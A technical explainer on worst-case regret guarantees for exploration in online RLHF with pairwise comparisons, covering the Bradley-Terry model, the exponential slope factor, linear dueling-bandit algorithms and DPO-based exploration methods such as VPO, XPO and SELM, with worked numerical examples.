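# Worst-case regret guarantees for exploration in online RLHF with pairwise preferences

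## The learning problem: comparisons, rewards and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons from a fixed model before training. In online RLHF, people keep comparing new answers that the model produces during training, and their earlier comparisons determine which answers it produces next.

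This makes online RLHF a problem of exploration as well as training. A model that only repeats the kind of answer it already rates highly may never produce a better one, and people cannot prefer an answer they have not seen. But most unusual answers are worse, so trying them loses reward. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total reward a learner loses during training by not knowing the best answer from the start. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some function of the number of comparisons.

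Many of the bounds for online RLHF grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) called this dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model", the standard model of how people compare things. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented an algorithm whose data requirement grows only polynomially with the range. Whether the exponential appears depends a good deal on which loss is measured and which answers the learner presents for comparison.

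### One round of learning

Learning runs for T rounds. In round t, a prompt x_t arrives and the learner produces two responses, y_t and y'_t. A person says which one they prefer, and the learner uses this single bit of feedback to update before the next prompt.

A policy π, such as a language model, assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The first response of each pair comes from the learner's current policy, π_t, and the second comes from a comparison policy, which depends on the algorithm. In the basic protocol that Xie and colleagues describe, the comparison policy is also π_t. In their own algorithm, it is the reference policy π_ref, the fixed model from which training starts.

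Most of the theory treats a whole response as one choice out of many. This makes the problem what the older literature calls a contextual dueling bandit, in which the prompt is the context, the responses are the "arms" or "actions", and each comparison between two responses is a "duel".

### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between labels and quality is an assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry model every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r⋆(x, y), and a person prefers y to y' with probability

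P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 50%. The response with the higher reward is preferred with probability 73% when the gap is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5. Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption, because no reward function can reproduce a cycle in which people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a general preference model without rewards, but most work on regret assumes Bradley–Terry.

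The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves every preference probability unchanged. No number of comparisons can determine the rewards beyond one unknown constant per prompt. For this reason, *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences (2026)* states all its guarantees in terms of comparison probabilities. The constant does not affect the optimal policy, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It also cancels in the regret, which subtracts one reward from another on the same prompt.

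Adding a constant to the reward causes trouble for an algorithm that looks for reward functions under which the best policy would do very well, because it raises that policy's value without changing the fit to the comparisons. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by allowing only reward functions whose average is zero under a fixed "calibration policy". *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gets the same effect by subtracting the calibration policy's average reward from the objective.

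### The reward range and the slope factor

Let R be the largest possible reward difference between two responses to the same prompt. The slope of the logistic function, σ'(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is 1/4 at a gap of zero and falls off like e^(−z) as the gap grows. The slope factor is its inverse at the far end of the range:

κ = 1/σ'(R) = e^R + 2 + e^(−R), or about e^R.

κ is the largest factor by which a small error in a preference probability can grow when it is converted into an error in reward. It equals 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the better response's win probability in the most lopsided pair. If that response wins 99.9% of the time, κ is about 1,000. Chen and colleagues point out that such lopsided pairs are common in practice, for instance when a question has a unique correct solution.

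Authors write the range of rewards in different ways. Two papers on dueling bandits centre the rewards on zero: *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; algorithm SI-CDB) and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026; algorithm GINOP). *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026; algorithm DEPO) uses one symbol for the size of rewards and another for the gap between them.

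| Work | Rewards lie in | Reward range R |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | [−R_max/2, R_max/2] | R_max |
| Xie and colleagues | [0, R_max], for a whole response | R_max |
| Li and Yan | [0, r_max] | r_max |
| Zhang and colleagues (SI-CDB) | [−B, B] | 2B |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | [−S, S] | 2S |
| Zhang and colleagues (DEPO) | [0, R_max], with gaps of at most S | S |
| Wu and colleagues | [0, 1] | 1 |

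A factor e^(2B) in the SI-CDB paper is therefore e^R, the same size as e^(R_max) in Chen's. The symbol κ also needs care because the DEPO paper uses κ_S for the slope itself, so a small value is the bad case.

### Three responses

Take one prompt and three responses: a best response, a candidate that is worse by 1, and a weak response that is worse than the best by 10. Here R = 10 and κ is about 22,000. (This is also the case S = 5 that Ben Yahmed and colleagues use to show how quickly κ gets out of hand.)

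Suppose the learner evaluates its responses by comparing them with the weak one. The best response wins with probability σ(10) = 0.99995 and the candidate with probability σ(9) = 0.99988, so the best response loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the candidate about once in 8,100. Nearly every label is therefore the same for both responses.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on this. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for two candidate win probabilities it equals the evidence that an average label adds in favour of the true one. The unit is the nat; one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Zhang and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry the divergence between a true reward gap and a mistaken one is

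½ · σ'(ξ) · (error in the gap)²,

where ξ is some point between the two gaps. The slope thus sets the worth of a comparison directly. For a true gap of 10 and a mistaken gap of 9 the divergence is 0.0000326 nats, which means about 30,700 comparisons per nat. If 9 is true and 10 is the mistake, it is 0.0000454 nats, or about 22,000 comparisons.

If the learner instead compares the best response directly with the candidate, the best response wins with probability σ(1) = 0.731, whereas two equally good responses would each win half the time. The divergence between these two cases is 0.111 nats per comparison, so about 9 comparisons give one nat. Both tests concern an error of one unit of reward, but reaching odds of 100 to 1 (4.6 nats) takes around 40 labels with the direct comparison and over 140,000 with the comparison against the weak response when the true gap is 10.

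Even a well-designed algorithm constantly runs the second kind of test if it draws the second response from a fixed, mediocre comparison policy. Each label then becomes less informative as the algorithm's own policy improves.

### The KL penalty and the DPO identity

In practice developers do not maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which keeps the model in the region where the reward estimates are accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The KL-regularised objective is

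J_β(π) = E[r⋆(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

with the expectation over prompts and over responses from π. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Some papers, Wu and colleagues among them, write η for 1/β, and several bandit papers use the letter β for something else entirely, the width of a confidence set. Li and Yan cite values of 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

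The best policy for a reward function r under this objective has a closed form:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy reweights the reference model towards high rewards and never rules a response out altogether. With a reference policy that is uniform over the three responses and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the best response 73%, the candidate 27% and the weak response 0.003%. With β = 0.02 the candidate's share shrinks to about 2 parts in 10^22.

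Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, then subtract the same expression for a second response, so that the awkward Z(x) cancels:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π_r(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)).

The second line expresses the reward difference in terms of policies alone, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on that difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts this expression inside σ and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Because each policy defines an implicit reward function, later algorithms can explore by adding a single term to the DPO loss.

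### Four kinds of regret

Researchers use four measures of loss, and a bound on one may imply little about another. The table gives the loss for a single round under each measure. In the last column, the learner draws the candidate as its first response and the weak response as its second.

| Regret | Charge in round t | Candidate against weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward regret | r⋆(y⋆) − r⋆(y_t) | 1 |
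| Two-response regret | 2r⋆(y⋆) − r⋆(y_t) − r⋆(y'_t) | 11 |
| Preference regret | P(y⋆ ≻ y'_t) − P(y_t ≻ y'_t) | 0.000078 |
| KL-regularised regret | J_β(π⋆_β) − J_β(π_t) | 1.31, for β = 1 and a uniform π_ref |

Here y⋆ is the best response, π⋆_β is the policy that maximises J_β, and for random policies one takes averages.

Reward regret is the simplest measure. It counts the gap in reward only for the response the learner would actually give to a user, and treats the second response as an experiment that doesn't count. Two-response regret counts the gaps for both, which makes sense if people have to read both. It is always at least as large as reward regret, so an upper bound on it also bounds reward regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues halve it and call it average regret; they also define a "weak" regret that counts only the gap for the better response of the pair. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits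 over Continuous Action Spaces (2026)* adds two gaps in win probability instead of two gaps in reward, a version it traces to work from 2012.

Preference regret measures how much less often the learner's response beats the comparison response than the best response would. It can be small just because the comparison response is weak. A learner that offers the candidate against the weak response for 10,000 rounds has a reward regret of 10,000 but a preference regret of 0.78. If the comparison policy produced the best response instead, the same candidate would add 0.23 to the preference regret per round, about 3,000 times as much. A low preference regret therefore means little unless the comparison policy is known. Chen and colleagues hold that policy fixed while they measure the regret, and replace it with a better one at intervals. The DEPO version of Zhang and colleagues lets the policy vary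 with the round, so the measure depends on what the algorithm does.

KL-regularised regret in each round is β times the KL divergence from π_t to π⋆_β, so it vanishes only when the two policies agree. At β = 1 in the example, a learner that always gave the best response would still incur regret of 0.31 per round, because π⋆_β spreads some probability over the other responses. Xie and colleagues observe that a small enough β turns a bound on the regularised objective into a bound on plain reward. The conversion adds at most β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy, and that divergence is log 3, about 1.1, for the three responses. This helps only if the bound remains useful when β is small, and a bound that contains e^(1/β) grows too quickly as β shrinks.

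### Sample complexity and the worst case

A regret bound also limits how much data the learner needs. If regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the average loss per round is at most C/√T. The best of the policies played is at least as good as the average, and so, in expectation, is one picked at random. Setting C/√T equal to a target error ε gives

T = C²/ε².

Xie and colleagues return the best policy and suggest using validation data to find it. The basic routine of Chen and colleagues instead returns a uniform mixture. If C has a factor of κ, the number of comparisons has a factor of κ², which is almost 500 million for the three responses.

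Many newer bounds have the form C√T + D, where D grows at most logarithmically in T. A κ inside D adds a term of order D/ε to the sample complexity, and its contribution to the average regret shrinks as T grows. A large D still matters because no learner can lose more than R per round in reward. A bound on reward regret is therefore uninformative when it exceeds R·T, and a large D keeps it above that level for many rounds. Where the total regret grows only like log T, as it can under a KL penalty, the required T is of order 1/ε up to logarithms. The error ε measures the same quantity as the regret, so a bound on preference regret yields a policy with a nearly optimal win rate against the comparison policy but does not guarantee anything further about reward.

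"Worst-case" means that the bound holds for any prompt distribution and every true reward function in a stated class with range R, including functions under which some pairs of responses differ in reward by the full R. The guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the labels and the learner's own random choices, so an unlikely run of misleading labels can still make the bound fail. The theorems do not apply if the true reward function lies outside the class or if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

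### Estimating rewards and deciding what to try

Nearly all the algorithms start from maximum likelihood. For each candidate reward function r, the learner sums −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all past comparisons, and the function with the smallest total is the best fit. A confidence set contains the best fit and every other function whose total is almost as small. In SI-CDB, Zhang and colleagues allow a margin of order R · log(N/δ), where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. They prove that, with this margin, the true reward function stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

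Such a set constrains rewards only through the preference probabilities they imply. The true reward gap between the best response and the weak one is 10. After 1,000 comparisons of the two, a reward function that puts the gap at 9 has an expected log-likelihood only 0.03 nats below that of the true function, so it remains well inside the set. After 1,000 comparisons of the best response with the candidate, the expected shortfall is 111 nats for a function that rates those two as equal.

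Optimism is the usual rule for choosing what to try next. The learner acts as if the most favourable reward function in the confidence set were true. An exploration bonus, a term that favours responses whose reward is uncertain and may be high, has much the same effect without searching the set. Xie and colleagues give the standard justification that either the favourable view is right and the learner collects a high reward, or it is wrong and the learner finds out. Direct reward feedback reveals such a mistake, but a comparison needs a second response that can expose it, and the weak response hardly ever does.

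The analysis also needs a limit on how often optimistic predictions can be wrong. The eluder dimension of a class of functions is roughly the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, for each query, two functions in the class agree closely on all the earlier queries but disagree on this one. For linear functions of d features it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, but for other classes it can be far larger. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making (2023)* notes that even a single ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many neural networks, has an exponentially large eluder dimension, and that a different algorithm can do better on that class than the dimension suggests. When the eluder dimension is small, the prediction errors of an optimistic learner add up to at most about the square root of the product of the eluder dimension, the confidence margin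 and T, which is where the √T in most regret bounds comes from. In a standard analysis of comparison data, these are errors in preference probability, and converting them to errors in reward can multiply them by κ.

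## Linear rewards: a bonus built from feature coverage

The conversion from preference errors to reward errors is easiest to follow when rewards are linear. Suppose a known feature map φ turns every prompt and response into a vector of d numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

r⋆(x, y) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(x, y)⟩.

The learner knows φ and has to estimate the weights θ⋆. Feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ⋆ has length at most R/2, so no two responses differ in reward by more than R. The learner has only d numbers to estimate, however many responses there are, and comparing two responses also improves its reward estimates for others it has never tried.

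A comparison gives information about θ⋆ only along the difference between the two feature vectors, z_t = φ(x_t, y_t) − φ(x_t, y'_t). The label o_t is 1 if the person prefers y_t, which happens with probability σ(⟨θ⋆, z_t⟩), and 0 otherwise.

### Estimating the weights

The estimate θ̂ maximises the likelihood of the past labels, less a small penalty on its own length. Setting the derivative to zero gives

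Σ (o_s − σ(⟨θ̂, z_s⟩)) z_s = (4/κ) θ̂,

where the sum runs over past rounds s. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use a penalty of this kind, and the steps below simplify their proof. They also show that the equation always has exactly one solution, which earlier work had not fully proved.

The covariance matrix

V = 4I + Σ z_s z_sᵀ

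records how well past comparisons cover each direction in feature space (I is the identity matrix). It supplies two measures of length. ‖u‖_V = √(uᵀVu) is large for an error u in a well-covered direction, and ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is large for a feature difference z in a poorly covered one. If all past comparisons had the same difference z, the second length would shrink like one over the square root of their number.

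Next the proof turns noise in the labels into an error in θ̂. Let ε_s = o_s − σ(⟨θ⋆, z_s⟩) be the noise in label s. By the mean value theorem, the fitted and the true win probability in round s differ by σ'(ξ_s) · ⟨θ̂ − θ⋆, z_s⟩, where ξ_s lies between the fitted and the true reward gap. Substituting this into the equation for θ̂ gives

H(θ̂ − θ⋆) = Σ ε_s z_s − (4/κ) θ⋆, with H = (4/κ)I + Σ σ'(ξ_s) z_s z_sᵀ.

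H resembles V but weights each comparison by the slope of σ at that comparison. Nobody knows these slopes, so the proof replaces every one of them with the smallest slope on the whole range, σ'(R) = 1/κ. H is then at least V/κ in every direction, and it follows that

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_V ≤ κ · ‖Σ ε_s z_s‖_{V⁻¹} + R.

This replacement introduces κ. It also requires the fitted rewards to stay within the range R, because the slope drops below 1/κ outside it. Di and colleagues assume that the slope has a positive lower bound everywhere, but the logistic function has one only on a bounded range. Other algorithms first compare random pairs until θ̂ is close to θ⋆.

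A standard concentration inequality bounds the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_V is at most

w = (κ/2) · √(d log(1 + T/d) + 2 log(1/δ)) + R

in all T rounds. The confidence set is therefore an ellipsoid around θ̂, long in the directions that past comparisons have covered badly.

### From the estimate to κd√T

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts this ellipsoid into an error bar for any pair of responses. The estimated reward gap between y and y' is off by at most w · b(y, y'), where

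b(y, y') = ‖φ(x, y) − φ(x, y')‖_{V⁻¹}.

This is the elliptical bonus, which the DEPO algorithm later applies to language-model training. It is large for pairs whose features differ in a way the learner has rarely tested.

The regret, however, depends on the best response y⋆, which the learner may not even have proposed. The rule for choosing the pair has to bridge this gap. In one such rule, the first response y_t is the leader, the response with the highest estimated reward r̂. The second is a challenger y'_t, which maximises r̂(y') + 2w · b(y_t, y'). The two-response regret of the round is

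2[r⋆(y⋆) − r⋆(y_t)] + [r⋆(y_t) − r⋆(y'_t)].

Replacing true rewards with estimates adds at most 2w · b(y⋆, y_t) + w · b(y_t, y'_t). The estimated gap r̂(y⋆) − r̂(y_t) is zero or negative, so the proof can drop one of its two copies. What remains is at most

r̂(y⋆) + 2w · b(y_t, y⋆) − r̂(y'_t) + w · b(y_t, y'_t).

The challenger scored at least as high as y⋆ on the rule's criterion, so the first two terms are at most r̂(y'_t) + 2w · b(y_t, y'_t). The regret of the round is therefore at most 3w · b(y_t, y'_t), which involves only the two responses the person saw.

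It remains to add up the bonuses. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + b(y_t, y'_t)². The determinant starts at 4^d and cannot exceed (4 + 4T/d)^d, because each feature difference has length at most 2. Taking logarithms, and using u ≤ 2 log(1 + u) for u between 0 and 1, gives the elliptical potential lemma:

Σ b(y_t, y'_t)² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

A learner can therefore be very uncertain about the pairs it compares only about d times, up to a logarithm. By Cauchy–Schwarz the bonuses themselves add up to at most √(2dT log(1 + T/d)), so

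two-response regret ≤ 3w · √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

The width w contributes κ√d and the sum of bonuses contributes √(dT), so the regret bound is κd√T up to logarithms. The factor κ multiplies √T because the width scales the bonus in every round. The rate is optimal apart from κ and logarithms, since a lower bound of order d√T holds for every algorithm.

The last column of the table gives, for d = 10 and δ = 1%, the number of rounds after which the bound first falls below 2R·T, the most that any learner could lose.

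| Reward range R | Better response wins at gap R | κ | √κ | Rounds until the bound says anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 3.1 | about 320,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 12.3 | about 24 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 148 | about 330 billion |

### What the covariance matrix leaves out

V counts comparisons without regard to how informative they are. The three responses from the earlier example show how misleading this count can be. If they have a single feature, with value 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the candidate and −1 for the weak one, and θ⋆ = 5, their rewards are 5, 4 and −5.

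Comparing the best response with the weak one adds 2² = 4 to V, while comparing it with the candidate adds 0.2² = 0.04. A label's information about θ⋆ is the squared feature difference times the slope. This product is 0.00018 for the first comparison and 0.0079 for the second, so the second is about 43 times as informative even though it adds a hundredth as much to V.

Dividing V by κ gives the lopsided comparison exactly the right credit, but it also divides the credit for the close comparison by 22,028, which leaves it over 4,300 times too small. A learner that is doing well compares good responses with each other, so most of its later comparisons are close and get far too little credit.

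### Three ways to choose the pair

*Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) introduced MaxInP, short for "maximum informative pair". The algorithm first collects the plausible winners, meaning every response y that satisfies r̂(y) − r̂(y') + w · b(y, y') ≥ 0 against each rival y'. It then picks the pair of plausible winners with the largest bonus b. With high probability y⋆ is among the plausible winners, so the bonus between y⋆ and either chosen response is no larger than the bonus of the chosen pair. Di and colleagues use this to bound the two-response regret by 4w · b(y_t, y'_t) per round, compared with a factor of 3w for the leader and challenger.

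MaxInP ignores estimated reward when choosing among the plausible winners, and this seems to hurt in practice. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) tested it with 50 responses per round and 10 features, and it did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. Di and colleagues, who tuned the confidence width of every algorithm, found a much smaller disadvantage.

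Bengs and colleagues' own algorithm, CoLSTIM, uses a leader and a challenger. To pick the leader, it adds random noise to each estimated reward to imitate a person's noisy choice. The noise can be arbitrarily small without affecting the theorem, because the challenger's bonus provides the exploration. CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds per run to choose pairs, while MaxInP took roughly 160.

The theorem for CoLSTIM bounds the expected average regret, which is half the two-response regret, by order d√T log T. The constant depends on the slope through the bonus, as in the proof above, and through a warm-up of random comparisons whose length is of order κ²d² log T. Bengs and colleagues take the smallest slope over a wider range than the true rewards span, so even for R = 2 their slope factor can reach 57 instead of 9.5. With 10 features and a horizon of a million rounds, the prescribed warm-up would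 then last over 4 million rounds, while their experiments used 500.

Their abstract also states a better rate, √(dT), but this requires an extra condition that forces V to grow in proportion to T in every direction, including that of θ⋆. The squared reward gaps between the paired responses must then add up to a multiple of T. Since the two-response regret of a round is at least the gap between its two responses, the regret would also grow in proportion to T. For a fixed nonzero θ⋆, the condition must therefore fail once T is large enough, which leaves the d√T rate.

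Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use no bonus. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, draws two weight vectors independently from a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the past labels, and proposes the best response under each. While θ⋆ is uncertain, the two draws differ and so do the responses. The algorithm also works with infinitely many responses, because it only has to maximise a reward function and need not keep a list of plausible winners.

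Plain posterior sampling can explore too little. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore added a term that favours weights under which high rewards were available in past rounds. For comparisons, Li and colleagues measure this optimism relative to the other response in each past pair, which removes a hard-to-control cross term from the proof. The algorithm also did well in their simulations without the optimistic term, though they have no theorem for that version.

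Their bound on the expected average regret has the explicit factor 10e^(R/2), so it grows like √κ · d√T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list it as κd√T, which overstates it. The square root comes from a trade-off. If m is the weight on the optimistic term, the proof bounds the regret by a quantity of order

e^R · d · m · T + (d log T)/m,

and choosing m near e^(−R/2)/√T balances the two parts. At R = 10 this replaces a factor of 22,028 with one of 148, before constants. To set m the learner must know R and T in advance, and the theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior, whereas the simulations use approximate ones.

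| Algorithm | Pair | Regret | Bound, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | most uncertain pair of plausible winners | average | κd√T |
| CoLSTIM | leader, then challenger | expected average | κd√T, plus a warm-up of order κ²d² |
| FGTS.CDB | best responses under two sampled weight vectors | expected average | e^(R/2) · d√T |

The published theorems for all three algorithms read d√T, because their authors treat R as a constant.

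### Nearly deterministic labels

The first power of κ is too pessimistic because the standard proof assumes the noisiest possible labels, with variance 1/4, and the smallest possible slope, 1/κ, in the same rounds. Under Bradley–Terry these cannot occur together, because the variance of a label equals the slope of σ at that reward gap. Lopsided comparisons, where the slope is smallest, therefore have hardly any noise.

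Di and colleagues improve the noise half of the argument. Their algorithm, VACDB, sorts comparisons into layers by the uncertainty of the pair. In each layer it compares uncertain pairs until none remain, drops the responses that have fallen too far behind, and passes the rest to a stricter layer. It estimates the variance of the labels from the data and narrows its confidence sets when the variance is low. With v_t for the variance of label t, the average regret is with high probability of order

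κd · √(Σ v_t) + d(κ²/16 + κ),

up to logarithms. The abstract gives the bound as d√(Σ v_t) + d, with the slope left out.

If every comparison had a reward gap of 10, the variances over a million rounds would add up to 45 instead of the maximum of 250,000, and the leading term would shrink by a factor of 74. It would still be √κ · d√T, because VACDB does not change the earlier step in which the smallest slope puts a factor of κ in front. The additive term is even larger, at about 30 million times d for R = 10.

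Di and colleagues note that with fully deterministic labels the regret would be of order d. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't cover that case, because its label variance approaches zero only as the reward gap, and with it κ, goes to infinity.

Low variance also conflicts with low regret. Labels are nearly deterministic only when the reward gap is large, and then the worse response adds a large regret. As a learner improves, the rewards of its two responses get closer and the variance rises towards 1/4. For any algorithm whose two-response regret grows more slowly than T, the sum of variances over all rounds approaches T/4, and the leading term is again of order κd√T. The proof needs only the variances from rounds in which VACDB explores, so the bound can be better than this when exploration ends early.

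Simulations suggest that κ overstates the difficulty of ordinary problems. Di and colleagues tested VACDB on 32 responses, one for each combination of five features set to −1 or 1, and multiplied θ⋆ by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Larger multipliers widen the reward range, so κ rises steeply, yet VACDB's regret fell. Every response in this test had close neighbours to compare it with, which would not be true in a worst case.

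The slope half of the argument can be improved too. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study what happens when an adversary flips up to C of the labels. Their first algorithm uses the smallest slope throughout, and its two-response regret is of order κd(√T + C), so κ magnifies deliberate label errors as well as random ones. Their second algorithm estimates the slope separately for each comparison, which removes κ from the leading term for linear rewards. GINOP and the SI-CDB algorithm of Zhang and colleagues later do the same for general reward functions.

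## Optimistic terms added to DPO: VPO, XPO and SELM

The bonuses described so far depend on a known feature map that makes rewards linear, and nobody has such a map for language model responses. A confidence set needs no features, but searching it for the most favourable reward function is intractable when the reward functions are large neural networks. In one week of May 2024, three groups independently published methods that avoid both problems by adding a single optimistic term to the DPO loss. The methods are value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), by Cen, Mei and colleagues; exploratory preference optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues; and SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024).

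### One objective for fitting and exploring

Let L_t(r) be the log-likelihood of the first t labels under a reward function r. Let J(r, π) be the KL-regularised objective with r in place of the true reward, and let J⋆(r) be the highest value any policy reaches under r. All three algorithms start from

r_{t+1} = the r that maximises L_t(r) + α · J⋆(r),

and then play the policy that is optimal for r_{t+1}. Chen and colleagues call α · J⋆(r) a reward-based exploration bonus. With α = 0 the rule is plain maximum likelihood. With α = 10, a reward function that promises one more unit of value wins as long as its log-likelihood is less than 10 nats lower.

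Li and Yan point out that this is the Lagrangian form of optimism over a confidence set. The weight α replaces the set's fixed margin with a penalty for each nat of log-likelihood lost, so the learner never has to construct the set.

### From a reward bonus to a DPO term

The maximisation inside J⋆ looks expensive, but the DPO identity removes it. The best policy π_r for reward r reaches the value

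J⋆(r) = E_{y ∼ π_r}[r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

By the identity, the expression in brackets equals β log Z(x) for every response y. Its average is therefore the same whichever policy draws y, and the calibration policy π_cal can take the place of π_r. VPO admits only reward functions that average zero under π_cal, so the reward drops out:

J⋆(r) = −β E_{y ∼ π_cal}[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

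The part with π_ref does not depend on the policy in training. What remains is a single loss to minimise over policies:

DPO loss + αβ · E_{y ∼ π_cal}[log π(y|x)].

The zero-average condition disappears as well, because every policy is optimal for some reward function that satisfies it.

For the three responses from earlier, with β = 1 and both π_ref and π_cal uniform, the formula gives J⋆ = 2.88, which matches a direct calculation from the rewards. The weak response contributes 3.07, and the other two together contribute −0.19. A high value therefore corresponds mainly to a very low probability for responses that the calibration policy would produce.

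### What the term does to the policy

Training with the extra term lowers the probability of responses typical of π_cal, which leaves more for other responses. This amounts to optimism because a policy's implicit reward for a response is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, so lowering the probability of calibration responses raises the implied advantage of some other responses over them. The DPO loss prevents this where past comparisons have measured the advantage well. Elsewhere, the advantage can grow, and the policy then produces the responses that have it.

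For a policy with one adjustable score (logit) per response, a gradient step on the extra term changes the score of response y in proportion to π(y) − π_cal(y). For the optimal policy in the example, this difference is +0.40 for the best response, −0.06 for the candidate and −0.33 for the weak response.

This formula also shows how training can differ from what the theorems assume. If π_cal = π_ref, the average gradient is zero at the start, when π equals π_ref. The term then amplifies whatever differences the first labels create. The theorems assume that the learner finds the global optimum, where an untested response can receive the highest reward the data allow. Gradient steps from the reference policy may never reach that optimum. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term makes the objective non-convex, and they expect optimisation to get harder as β shrinks.

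Zhang and colleagues justify SELM differently. They observe that DPO alone already lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses and so favours unseen responses indiscriminately. Their theorem is that the extra term lowers the probability of responses drawn from a policy that minimises implicit reward under a KL penalty. But solving for that policy gives π_ref itself, whatever the implicit reward. The theorem therefore restates the definition of the term and does not show that the exploration is selective.

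### Which responses to compare

| Algorithm | Responses compared | Policy in the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | both from the current policy π_t | any fixed π_cal |
| XPO | one from π_t, one from π_ref | π_ref |
| SELM, as tested | one new response and two from a dataset, of which a ranker keeps the best and the worst | the model from the previous iteration |

VPO optimistically estimates how much better a response is than those from π_cal, but it collects comparisons between two responses from π_t. Unless π_t happens to produce responses like those from π_cal, these comparisons provide little information about that advantage. XPO draws its second response from the same policy that appears in its extra term, so each comparison tests the optimistic estimate that led to it. XPO can also reuse the reference responses it has already collected to compute this term, which is α times the sum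 of log π(y'_i) over past rounds i.

Xie and colleagues state that drawing both responses from π_t can make the algorithm fail to explore when β is small, even if π_ref covers good responses well. A general version of XPO allows any fixed comparison policy, or a uniform mixture of all past policies. Li and Yan later constructed small examples on which both VPO's sampling rule and the rule that always compares with π_ref stall for exponentially many rounds.

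### Tokens and coverage in XPO

VPO and SELM treat a whole response as one action, while XPO's analysis treats each token as an action in a decision process whose state is the prompt plus the text so far. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and its reward is the sum of its token rewards, but people label only whole responses.

The DPO identity survives this change. Any policy in the analysis corresponds to an estimate of the future value of each possible next token. Xie and colleagues prove that, for every response,

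β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r⋆(x, y) − V(x) + the sum of the Bellman errors along y.

V(x) is the policy's estimate of the prompt's value. A Bellman error is the difference between the estimated value at one token and that token's reward plus the estimated value of the text that follows. The optimal policy has no Bellman errors, so in that case the formula reduces to the earlier identity. Fitting DPO to whole responses therefore also fits the token values, even though individual tokens have no labels.

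The formula requires that a state and an action determine the next state, which is true of text. XPO's guarantee covers any problem with this property, even if the learner does not know the transitions in advance. If transitions are random, the formula does not hold for individual responses.

XPO also replaces the dimension d with a measure that needs no features. The coverability of a class of policies is

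C_cov = min over distributions μ of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where the largest ratio runs over all prompts, responses and policies in the class. A small value means that one well-chosen distribution covers everything the policies might do. Equivalently, C_cov adds up, over all responses, the highest probability that any policy gives each one, and averages the total over prompts. It is at most 2 for a class of two policies and at most 1,000 if there are 1,000 possible responses.

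The learner doesn't have to know the distribution μ, which appears only in the analysis. Earlier guarantees for online RLHF without deliberate exploration used π_ref instead of μ. If π_ref produces the best response with probability one in a million and some policy in the class always produces it, the ratio of their probabilities is a million, while C_cov can still be 2.

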